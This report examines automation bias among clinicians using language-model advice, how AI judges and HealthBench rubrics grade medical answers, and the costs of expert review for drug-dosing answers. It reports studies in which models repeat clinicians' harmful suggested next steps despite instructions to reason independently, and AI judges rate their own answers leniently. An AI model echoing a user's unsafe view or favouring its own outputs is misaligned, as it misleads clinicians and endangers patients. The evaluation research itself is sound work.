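Warning people about automation bias does not seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 of them worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. The second group scored significantly lower. The newsletter AI-Rx reports a score of 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions and a gap of 14 percentage points. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

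Experience makes reviewers somewhat less likely to accept a tool's wrong verdict. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A senior pharmacist may therefore use a dosing tool more safely than a junior one, but would still need protection from its mistakes.

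People can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

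Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not tell from physicians' notes which physicians had help from a chatbot. This suggests that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a wrong one.

### Judging first, then seeing the tool's answer

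One way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to ask for it before showing the tool's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

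Even after committing to an answer, the physicians gave it up about a third of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first helped.

Studies disagree on whether AI advice helps more before or after reviewers form their own judgement. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own judgement. It cites another in which veterinary radiologists did better with the advice first, because they rarely changed an opinion once they had given it. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a recent trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether its opinion came first or second.

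Kim and colleagues had 50 pharmacists do the pill-checking task with advice shown either before or after their decision, but they report trust, not accuracy. In one condition, the program gave advice only when its result differed from the pharmacist's decision. When it contradicted a correct approval, trust fell by an average of 18 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 16 when pharmacists saw the wrong advice from the start. Correct advice typically changed trust by only about 3 points. Users could quickly lose trust in a tool that often contradicts their good judgements, and then doubt it even when it is right.

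Even if the order doesn't affect accuracy, asking for the reviewer's verdict before showing the tool's lets the developer count the mistakes the reviewer then corrects and the new ones they make, as the dermatology researchers did.

The tool should also give its verdict before it sees the human's answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 versions of eight language models 61 difficult hospital cases, with and without a clinician's opinion. When the opinion left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own lists. GPT-4o dropped by 30 points, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro was unaffected. Many models also repeated harmful next steps that the clinician had suggested, despite instructions to do their own analysis. A reviewer who asks "80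 mg twice a day is right for her, isn't it?" may therefore get a repetition of their own view that looks like an independent second opinion. Telling the models that the clinician was uncertain reduced the problem.

### Sources, explanations and calculators

Showing sources should let a reviewer check the evidence instead of trusting the verdict. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each source supported the AI's answer, and these ratings were closely related to whether they followed it:

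| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting a supported answer was usually sensible, since the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because they had already accepted the AI's answer.

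A dosing tool could easily produce this situation without fabricating anything, by approving the twice-daily enoxaparin schedule and citing the label's main dosing paragraph. It should therefore show the whole dosing section, not just the passage that matches its verdict.

Explaining a tool's verdict may not stop reviewers from accepting its errors. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

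A calculator might avoid some of these problems because it supplies a number and leaves the verdict to the reviewer, but none of these trials tested one. For the 82-year-old woman, the reviewer could check in seconds that the age, weight, sex and creatinine were entered correctly, and would not risk making a mistake in the formula. But the result would help only reviewers who know that clearance matters, unless the software displayed it automatically for every drug that the kidneys clear.

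### Critiques for lay raters

Developers might also want to help lay raters with a critique, in which a language model lists possible faults in an answer, or a debate, in which two models argue for opposite verdicts. The trials above don't show how well lay people would judge doses with such help, because all of them used clinicians or medical students. The medical students followed false alerts 64% of the time despite having training and a drug reference, which is a reason for caution.

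A critique could still be useful if it gives the rater something to look up. A lay rater who reads "This dose may be unsafe for her kidneys" has to trust the model. Given "Her creatinine clearance is 27, and the label recommends one dose a day below 30" instead, the rater can do much of the judging by running the calculator and comparing the critique with the label's table.

A false critique can look just as convincing. It might cite the label's main paragraph to show that 80 mg once a day is only half the usual daily dose, which would be accurate but irrelevant to this patient. In a debate, the opposing model could cite the kidney table, and the rater would then only have to check which rule covers a clearance of 27. If neither model mentioned kidneys, the debate would not help the rater.

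### Planting the tool's mistakes

Planted errors are the best-supported way to measure automation bias, since most of the experiments above depend on them, but there is less evidence that they cure it. Lyell and colleagues report that exposing people to automation failures, training them about the bias and prompting them to verify have all had little success. Some people open the information that contradicts a wrong verdict but don't take it in, and accept the verdict anyway.

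To measure the bias in its own reviewers, a developer needs wrong answers that the tool flags and wrong answers that it approves. Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors when the tool flags them, but only 15 of 50 when it approves them. Their overall score of 60% describes neither situation. The detection rate in real use depends on how often the tool itself is right:

detection rate with tool = d × 90% + (1 − d) × 30%

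where d is the tool's own detection rate. With d at 80%, reviewers using the tool would catch 78% of errors. If they catch 60% unaided, the tool is worth having, and would be worth having for any d above 50%. The developer should run the same test with correct answers, some of which the tool wrongly flags, because a tool can pass on missed errors and still make reviewers reject too many good answers.

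When a study plants errors to test whether reviewers defer to the tool, the errors that the tool approves should resemble those it misses in real use. Reviewers might easily catch an incorrect 800 mg dose that the tool has approved, yet accept an incorrect twice-daily schedule that comes with the same approval and a citation to the drug label.

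## AI judges and answers that may be better than the expert's

In those experiments, a person always gave the final verdict. Developers who need many verdicts often let a language model grade the answers alone. Researchers usually test such an AI judge by checking whether it agrees with physicians. That test has limits even when the physicians are right, and its results are harder to interpret when the model being graded gives better answers than the physicians do.

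### How HealthBench scores an answer

Much of this research uses HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message that the tested model must answer. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a reimplementation, 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on the original test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), HealthBench has 48,562 grading criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. About 39% of them concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 16% awareness of context, which includes asking for missing facts.

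Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and the answer and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it. The score is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) show how this works in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, using an answer from their company's medical assistant. The user's patient has haemophilia and falling blood pressure, and is still bleeding into a joint after treatment with clotting factor.

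| Criterion | Worth | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer earns −3 of a possible 25 points, a score of −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues raise negative scores to 0, whereas Inspect Evals allows individual answers to score below 0 and applies a minimum of 0 only to the average. If every answer has a minimum score of 0, a useless answer can score the same as one that would kill the patient.

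An answer that tells the user to call for help at once, mentions fluids and recommends ten times the right dose of clotting factor could score 25 out of 25, because the last criterion requires only a specific dose. A more cautious answer that left the dose to a haematologist would score 17. The grader would penalise the overdose only if it could identify the right dose and applied the criterion as if it required that dose.

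### What the grader's agreement with physicians shows

HealthBench's developers compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts and reported a macro F1 score of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applies HealthBench to the AI summaries in Google's search results, reports 0.707 for a repeat of the test on a sample. The F1 score for "met" is

F1 = 2 × criteria that both call met / (grader's "met" verdicts + physicians' "met" verdicts)

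The macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would score 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of 0.44. A grader that chose "met" at random 77% of the time would average 0.50.

If GPT-4.1 grades answers as "met" about as often as the physicians do, a macro F1 of 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of 2 × 0.709 − 1, or about 0.42. The physicians' kappa with one another was about 0.36, so GPT-4.1 agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. That makes it a reasonable substitute for a typical physician. But a grader that shared the physicians' mistakes would score higher on these measures than one that corrected them.

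The test also covers only a small part of the grader's work, because the physicians' verdicts all concern 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, physicians had written 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) for a single conversation. A required dose would normally be in one of those, and the 0.709 doesn't measure how well GPT-4.1 applies them. *GAPS* (2025) adds that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence, so an answer can meet them without following the guidelines.

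Newer benchmarks still test AI judges by their agreement with physicians. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader passes if its score reaches the lower quartile of three physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is easier to meet on a small test, because fewer answers give a wider interval.

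### Wrong doses that leave the score unchanged

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such criteria detect planted errors. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, and another model then inserted one error into each answer. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, wrong numerical thresholds and failures to ask for information. A grader scored the original and altered answers separately, using each benchmark's own criteria.

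The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the original answer won about 60% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In one example, a hundredfold overdose did not change the score. The clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that wrong doses and thresholds could change a patient's care, but these were among the errors the criteria detected least well.

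Ties remained the most common result with two other grading models, so the grader was not the main problem. Usually, no criterion mentioned the fact that had changed.

Checking each claim against search results worked better. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs with tied scores and caught about 78% of the planted errors. Wrong doses were among the errors caught most often. But the method also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been right. Even so, a pharmacist reviewing every flagged answer would have to read more than half of the originals.

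The grading criteria can also be faulty. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) asked five AI judges to look for faults in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench with 525 conversations based on clinicians' questions and 1,135 criteria. By majority vote, the judges found that 56% of the criteria were too rigid or tested the wrong thing, and that 89% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the question called for. These figures are shaky, because the judges disagreed about which criteria were faulty (kappa between 0.08 and 0.30) and no clinician checked their findings.

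Dixit and Hosseini have stronger evidence about criteria that award full points for "at least one of the following". If a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning kidney function, recent bleeding or other blood thinners, an answer that mentions only bleeding gets all 6. It would get 2 if each item were a separate 2-point criterion. In 52 of 219 such criteria, the tested answer met exactly one option. Splitting all the bundled criteria lowered six models' average scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. Bundling therefore matters little for choosing between models, but it can hide that a model never mentions kidney function.

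### What the judge has to agree with

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of AI judges. In the 13 that reported how often the judge and human experts gave the same verdict, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Agreement was lowest on a task that required fine distinctions between biomedical terms and highest on scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines.

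In one of the reviewed studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Agreeing with at least one expert is easy because, when experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches one of them. If three experts split on 60% of answers, a judge who tossed a coin would match at least one expert on all of those and on half of the rest, or 80% overall, but would match the majority only half the time. The study's judge may have done better than chance, especially if its scale had more than two grades, but the 83% alone can't show that.

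An AI judge can also agree with people on ordinary items but be weak at finding errors. Li and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people about whether medical concepts were valid (kappa 0.78). When researchers altered the concepts, agreement fell to a kappa of 0.24.

AI judges do much better when the question is narrow. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, the AI judge agreed with trained annotators on 95% of rubric items overall and on more than 91% in every subgroup. The judge had the relevant data from the patient's record, and many items were specific, such as whether the answer reported a value correctly. Much of this is checking for a match, and an AI judge could probably apply the criterion "80 mg of enoxaparin once every 24 hours" just as well.

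*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* tested nine AI judges on short answers to medical students' flashcards. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the consensus of ten physicians, while individual physicians averaged 0.71 with the consensus of the other nine. Physicians could decline to judge an answer, and the typical physician did so for 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% for the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash never declined, so a developer who replaced the physicians with it would get similar verdicts on average but lose a useful sign of which verdicts to distrust.

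### Leniency and self-preference

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* comes closest to the case of the missing creatinine. The researcher deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models answer. The same models then judged whether each answer handled the missing information appropriately. The researcher and two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 answers without seeing the AI verdicts.

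The stricter clinician approved 52% of the sample and the other 70%, while the AI judges approved 66% to 84%. All four AI judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both clinicians. The gap between the AI judges and the majority of the three human raters grew from 21 to 29 percentage points for the 28 clinical answers where, in the author's view, deleting part of the message had removed information the model needed. However, the deletions were crude and often cut a message off mid-word.

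GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own answers overconfident, compared with 30% when the other three models judged them. This was partly because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. After adjustment for this, it still favoured its own answers by about 10 points. That result could be chance for one model, but the tendency of models to favour their own answers was statistically significant across all four.

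The German study found the same tendency in a much larger set of answers. Four of five judges marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families marked those answers correct. In five of six comparisons, judges also favoured answers from a related model. A developer who grades a new model with an older version of it may therefore overestimate the new model's quality.

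A weaker judge can shrink the differences between models' scores. With GPT-4.1 as grader, GPT-3.5 scored 0.16 on HealthBench and GPT-4o scored 0.32. When Inspect Evals used the cheaper GPT-4o mini as grader, GPT-4o's score stayed the same but GPT-3.5's rose to 0.22.

### Why several AI judges can miss the same error

A panel of judges catches more errors than one judge only if its members make different mistakes. The study of missing information makes it possible to check this. The stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 sampled answers. GPT-5.5 wrongly approved 17 of these, Claude Opus 4.8 approved 16, Gemini 3.5 Flash 12 and Grok 4.3 nine. If their misses were unrelated, all four would approve about

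24 × (17/24) × (16/24) × (12/24) × (9/24) ≈ 2

of the rejected answers. In fact they all approved eight. Some of the eight may reflect the clinician's strictness, since the more lenient clinician rejected only five of the answers that all four judges approved. But five is still more than two.

The judges also agreed most often where they were most lenient. They were unanimous on 88% of answers when the shortened question lacked necessary information, and on 65% when it was still answerable. A developer who treated unanimity as a sign of reliability would trust these judges most when they were overlooking missing facts.

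The German researchers tried many combinations of judges and picked the best one using the same questions they scored it on, which should have inflated its score. Even so, the best panel of five had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. This fits the finding, mentioned earlier, that nine leading models gave about as much information as two independent votes.

Li and colleagues explain that models from one family often have similar training data and the same gaps in knowledge. Of the studies they reviewed, 67% used OpenAI's models as judges. Models from different companies may also have been trained on much of the same public text. If that text gives the usual enoxaparin schedule far more often than the exception for kidney failure, several judges could miss the exception.

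The models' own answers also tended to fail on the same questions. The AI judges, by majority vote, rated each of the four models overconfident on between 10% and 34% of the shortened questions. If these failures were unrelated, all four models would almost never fail on the same question, but they did on three of the 50. Some questions are harder than others, which would produce this pattern even without a shared gap in knowledge. Either way, a model that wouldn't ask for a creatinine level itself seems a poor choice to judge whether another model should have asked for one.

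Requiring all four judges to approve an answer recovers some of the benefit. Under that rule, eight of the 24 rejected answers got through, compared with 17 when GPT-5.5 judged alone. A different kind of check, such as a kidney-function calculator, would probably help more than a fifth language model.

### When physicians no longer improve the answer

HealthBench also had physicians write answers, and graded those answers in the same way. Physicians working without AI scored 0.13. Those given answers from September 2024 models improved on them and scored 0.31. Those given answers from April 2025 models scored 0.48, while the models alone scored 0.49.

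The physicians' score of 0.13 is weak evidence of how much medicine they know. A typical conversation has 11 criteria, many of them about completeness, so a short reply loses points even if everything in it is right. In the Hannover study, the physicians' answers were less than half as long as the chatbot's. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses HealthBench Professional, reports length-adjusted scores for this reason.

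The comparison between 0.48 and 0.49 is fairer, since the physicians could keep the model's long answer and change only what they thought was wrong. But if a physician corrected a dangerous dose in an otherwise complete answer, the score would often have stayed the same, as it did in Farrow and colleagues' experiment. The grader also came from the same company as the models, so it may have scored the models' original wording higher.

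On HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenAI built both the product and the benchmark.

Results on diagnosis are harder to dismiss because the test cases have known diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes simulated cases in which an AI system and generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

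### Grading a model against a weaker expert

An expert who is less accurate than the model can't serve as the reference standard in the usual way. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives the right dose for 95% of questions and an expert for 90%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. For 1,000 questions:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 855 | 95 |
| Model wrong | 45 | 5 |

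If an expert gets 90% of doses right and a model gets 95% right, the model will score about 86% when the expert's doses are the answer key. A perfect model would score 90%, while a model that copied all the expert's answers, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Training on this key would therefore make the best model worse.

The expert and the model disagree on at least 140 questions, and the model is right on 95 of those. An expert who always overruled the model would lower the accuracy of the final answers from 95% to 90%. But if someone looked up the dose after each disagreement, and the lookup always gave the correct one, only the five questions that both got wrong would still be wrong. The final answers would be 99.5% right, which is better than the model or the expert alone.

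This gain depends on the expert deciding before seeing the model's answer, and on having a more reliable source to check both opinions against. The drug label and a calculation of creatinine clearance are enough for the 82-year-old woman, but many diagnoses can't be checked this way until the disease has run its course.

### From diagnosis to dosing

Microsoft's result gives some reason for optimism about dosing, because a system that asks good questions when diagnosing might also ask for a creatinine level. But a model could correctly diagnose the woman's clot from a few symptoms and still get the dose wrong by prescribing enoxaparin twice a day.

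*AI Consilium* reviews studies with mixed results. In a test on 2,400 real cases, accurate diagnosis did not ensure that models handled the rest of the patient's care well, including following treatment recommendations. In a later randomised trial, GPT-4 helped physicians make better decisions about care, though they took longer. Physicians with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, so physicians may find it hard to improve on a model's answers about care, not only diagnosis.

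Research on AI judges has also focused more on diagnosis than on treatment. Of the 54 studies of clinical decision support that Li and colleagues reviewed, 19 concerned diagnosis or screening and eight concerned treatment.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* tested 14 models in four clinical scenarios, one of which was medication safety. In each session, a model handled four consecutive requests that required it to find facts in a patient's record and sometimes to question a simulated patient. Claude Opus 4.7, since replaced by newer models, was the most consistent, but it met at least 60% of the criteria on all four requests in only 24% of the English sessions. Every model did worse when it had to question the patient, by 26 percentage points on average. These figures combine all four scenarios, but the enoxaparin question also requires knowing when to ask for a missing fact.

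A developer can test dosing more directly with questions that differ in only one number. If the 82-year-old's creatinine is 1.8 mg/dL, her clearance is just over 30 mL/min and the label's usual schedule applies. At 1.9, her clearance is about 29 and she should get one dose a day. A model that has only memorised a typical answer will get one of these questions wrong. A program can calculate the answer key for thousands of such patients, so neither a physician nor an AI judge has to grade the answers.

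### What an expert can still add

An automatically calculated answer key can still be wrong, for instance if the programmer forgets to multiply estimated creatinine clearance by 0.85 for women. The best models will then lose points for correct answers and appear weak at kidney dosing.

The developer could look for mistakes in the answer key by listing the questions on which several strong models give the same answer and the key gives a different one. The models' agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because models can share a mistake, so a pharmacist has to work out those doses from the label without seeing either answer. This is much less work than grading every answer, and the pharmacist can do it well without being more accurate than the models on average.

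Someone also has to choose which formula for estimating kidney function the answer key uses. A panel of AI judges can vote on one, but a hospital can't learn from that vote which formula its own staff follow, whereas a pharmacist who works there can say.

When approving an answer for a real patient, the expert may also know things that are not in the question. For example, the model is given only a creatinine of 2.0, but a pharmacist who calls the ward may learn that it was 1.2 yesterday and is still rising. In that case, the formula overestimates the patient's kidney function, and even the label's reduced dose should be reconsidered.

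## What each kind of review costs and when it is worth paying for

A pharmacist may spend ten minutes of paid time reviewing one answer if they have to phone a ward about a patient's rising creatinine. Whether the review is worth the money depends mostly on how often the model is wrong and how much harm a wrong dose would do.

### What a reviewer's time costs

The table shows US pay for 2025. The technician's wage comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pharmacy Technicians*, and the pharmacist's comes from Becker's Hospital Review, which used the bureau's data. The rest come from the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The last column gives the cost of four minutes of work, about as long as physicians took to grade a whole answer in the study by Bologna and colleagues.

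| Reviewer | Pay | Four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy technician | $22.00 an hour (median) | $1.47 |
| Typical US worker | $24.51 an hour (median) | $1.63 |
| Registered nurse | $101,420 a year (mean) | $3.25 |
| Pharmacist | $140,180 a year (mean) | $4.49 |
| Cardiologist | $454,940 a year (mean) | $14.58 |

This comparison uses the typical US worker's wage for lay raters, though online raters may earn much less, especially outside the US. At these wages, a pharmacist costs less than three times as much as a lay rater, and a trained technician costs slightly less than a lay rater. The real cost of an expert is higher because these wages exclude benefits and any fee to the agency that finds the expert.

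The cost of a review depends as much on how long it takes as on the reviewer's wage. The Hannover centre's experts needed 30 to 120 minutes to answer a drug question, which would cost $34 to $135 at a US pharmacist's wage. A nurse's 6.4-minute double check would cost about $5.

An AI judge's price depends on the model and the length of the text. The calculations below assume 5 cents per answer, and their results would change little if the true price were several times higher.

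### The rule for one answer

A check is worth paying for if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

b × d × H > c + (1 − b) × f × k

Here b is the base rate of wrong answers, d is the detection rate and H is the harm avoided, in dollars, each time the check catches an error. On the right side, c is the cost of the check, f is the false alarm rate and k is the cost of resolving a false alarm. The left side is the chance that the answer is wrong and the checker notices, multiplied by the harm avoided. The right side is the cost of the check, which the developer always pays, plus the average cost of false alarms.

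Suppose that 2% of answers are wrong and a pharmacist as good as the careful judge in the earlier example reads each one for $4.50. That judge catches 80% of errors and flags 4% of correct answers. Resolving a flag takes another 15 minutes with the drug label, or about $17. The check breaks even when

H = (4.50 + 0.98 × 0.04 × 17) / (0.02 × 0.80) ≈ $323

If only 1 answer in 200 is wrong, the break-even point rises to about $1,290. The pharmacist does the same work for the same pay but finds a quarter as many errors, so checking becomes harder to justify as models improve.

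H is the hardest number to estimate. Most wrong doses injure nobody, and a nurse or another pharmacist may stop some of them later. Edrees and colleagues studied overridden interaction alerts and found roughly one additional injury for every 20 inappropriate overrides. If dosing errors caused injuries at about the same rate, and an injury cost $20,000 (an assumed figure), H would be $1,000. The pharmacist's check would then be worth its cost if 2% of answers were wrong, but not if 0.5% were. H would be far higher for an 800 mg dose of enoxaparin.

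Catching an error also prevents harm only if somebody acts on the flag. If clinicians ignore three out of four true flags, H falls to a quarter of its value. A false alarm can itself harm a patient, for example by delaying an injection, and k should include that harm.

### A budget for 1,000 answers

The budget below is for a hypothetical set of 1,000 dosing answers, 20 of them wrong. It uses the prices above, $4.50 for a pharmacist to read an answer and $17 to resolve a flag. A lay rater costs $1.63 per answer. The budget assumes that the 15-minute review always reaches the right verdict.

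All the detection and false alarm rates are assumptions. The lay rater's rates come from the study of GPT-3 answers by Shekar and colleagues, and the single expert's rates are those of the careful judge. With two experts, an answer counts as flagged in the budget if either expert flags it. The assumed correlation between their misses is 0.5, close to the correlation in the simulation with pairs of nurses. The AI judge's rates are guesses.

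| Arrangement | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | Cost | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay rater | 13% | 5% | 2.6 | $2,510 | $970 |
| One expert | 80% | 4% | 16 | $5,440 | $340 |
| Two independent experts | 88% | 8% | 17.6 | $10,600 | $600 |
| AI judge, expert reviews flagged answers only | 60% | 10% | 12 | $1,920 | $160 |
| The same, plus expert audit of 10% of unflagged answers | 64% | 10% | 12.8 | $3,430 | $270 |

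Lay review is the most expensive way to find an error. Even if lay raters worked for free, pharmacists would still have to resolve about 52 flags to find fewer than three errors. That would cost $340 per error, which is no cheaper than having a pharmacist read every answer.

The average cost per error caught is a poor guide to which arrangement to buy, because the last few errors cost more to catch. Having one expert read every answer, instead of only those the AI judge flags, catches four more errors for an extra $3,520, or $880 each. Adding a second expert catches 1.6 more for about $5,200, or $3,200 each. Under these assumptions, the developer should do no checking if catching an error is worth less than $160, have an expert review only the flagged answers if it is worth between $160 and $880, have one expert read everything if it is worth between $880 and $3,200, and use two experts if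 it is worth more.

These thresholds move a long way when the assumed rates change:

| Changed assumption | Errors caught | Cost | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert detects 55% and flags 6% of correct answers | 11 | $5,690 | $520 |
| Two experts' misses are unrelated | 19.2 | $10,630 | $550 |
| AI judge detects 20% | 4 | $1,780 | $450 |
| AI judge detects 78% and flags 55% of correct answers | 15.6 | $9,480 | $610 |

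The rates in the first row come from the Shanghai pharmacists working without a model. If the two experts' misses are unrelated, each additional error the second expert catches costs about $1,600 instead of $3,200, so measures that keep raters independent can halve that cost. The 20% in the third row is the colonoscopy filter's result on the strongest model it checked.

The last row uses the rates that Farrow and colleagues found when they checked each claim against search results. With so many false alarms, reviewing only the flagged answers costs more than having one pharmacist read all 1,000, and it still misses more errors. The price of the AI judge hardly matters by comparison, since raising it from 5 to 50 cents an answer would add $450.

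### Sending the expert where the errors are

A developer usually knows something about each question before anyone checks the answer, but the budget treats all 1,000 answers alike. Suppose 100 of the questions concern anticoagulants or very old patients, and these account for 10 of the 20 errors. A pharmacist who reads all 100 answers catches eight errors for about $650, or $81 each. If the AI judge screens the other 900 and the pharmacist reviews its flags, they find six more for about $1,660. The two steps together catch 14 errors for $2,310, compared with 12 for $1,920 when the AI judge screens all 1,000 answers.

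This works because the base rate is 10% among the risky questions and about 1% among the rest. Errors in the risky group are also likely to do more harm, which the calculation doesn't include. The developer can define the group with a simple program that checks for certain drugs and ages, so the routing doesn't depend on an AI judge flagging that kidney function matters.

### Errors that nobody flags

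A pharmacist who reviews only flagged answers can't tell how many errors the AI judge missed. In the budget, the pharmacist sees 110 flagged answers, 12 of them wrong. Those 12 could be all the errors in the batch or only 12 out of 100, and the pharmacist would see almost the same thing either way.

The only way to find out is to review some of the unflagged answers. The budget has 890 of them, including eight errors. Reviewing a random tenth thoroughly, or 89 answers, costs about $1,510, and the sample will contain 0.8 errors on average. At nearly $1,900 per error, this is a poor way to catch mistakes. The sample also has a 43% chance of containing none of the eight errors, so a single audit that finds no errors proves very little.

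Its value is in measurement, and it grows as the batches add up. After ten batches, the AI judge has caught 120 errors and the audits have found about eight. Since the audits covered a tenth of the unflagged answers, the judge has missed about 80 in all, and its detection rate is

120 / (120 + 80) = 60%

With only eight errors found, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 78%. That range is still enough to distinguish a fairly useful judge from one that detects 20% of errors. If six of the eight errors are missed kidney adjustments, the developer also knows to send answers that may need such adjustments straight to a pharmacist.

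The developer should mix the audited answers with the flagged ones and hide which is which, so that automation bias doesn't make the AI judge look better than it is.

### Work that can be reused

Reusing an expert's answer key spreads its cost over many answers. Suppose two pharmacists each spend an hour working out the right dose for a question and the criteria for grading answers to it, at a total cost of $135. An AI judge can then use this key to grade each answer for 5 cents, while a pharmacist working without it would charge $4.50. If the AI judge applies the key as accurately as a pharmacist would, the key pays for itself after about 30 answers.

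Training can reach that number quickly because the model answers the same question many times and the judge scores every attempt. After 1,000 answers, the pharmacists' two hours have cost 13 cents per answer, and that figure falls further if later models answer the same question. Correcting a mistake in an existing answer key is an even better use of an expert's hour because it changes the score of every answer graded against that key.

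Approving answers for real patients does not get cheaper with volume. The pharmacist's decision about the 82-year-old woman depends on her weight and this morning's creatinine, so it can't be reused for the next patient, or even for her next week if her kidneys get worse. A program can reuse the rule about creatinine clearance below 30, but somebody still has to confirm that the facts are right and that the rule fits. That check costs about the same for the ten-thousandth patient as for the first. Companies that deploy such systems therefore have a strong reason to reduce human review as evidence of safety accumulates.

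### Utah's staged review

Utah is testing how to do this. Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant, launched a service there in January 2026 that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The state set aside some of its licensing rules for the trial. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has three phases:

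- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

An AI judge also reviews every conversation with a patient. At the price used above, human review would cost $4.50 per renewal in the first two phases and 23 to 45 cents in the third, though physicians would cost more.

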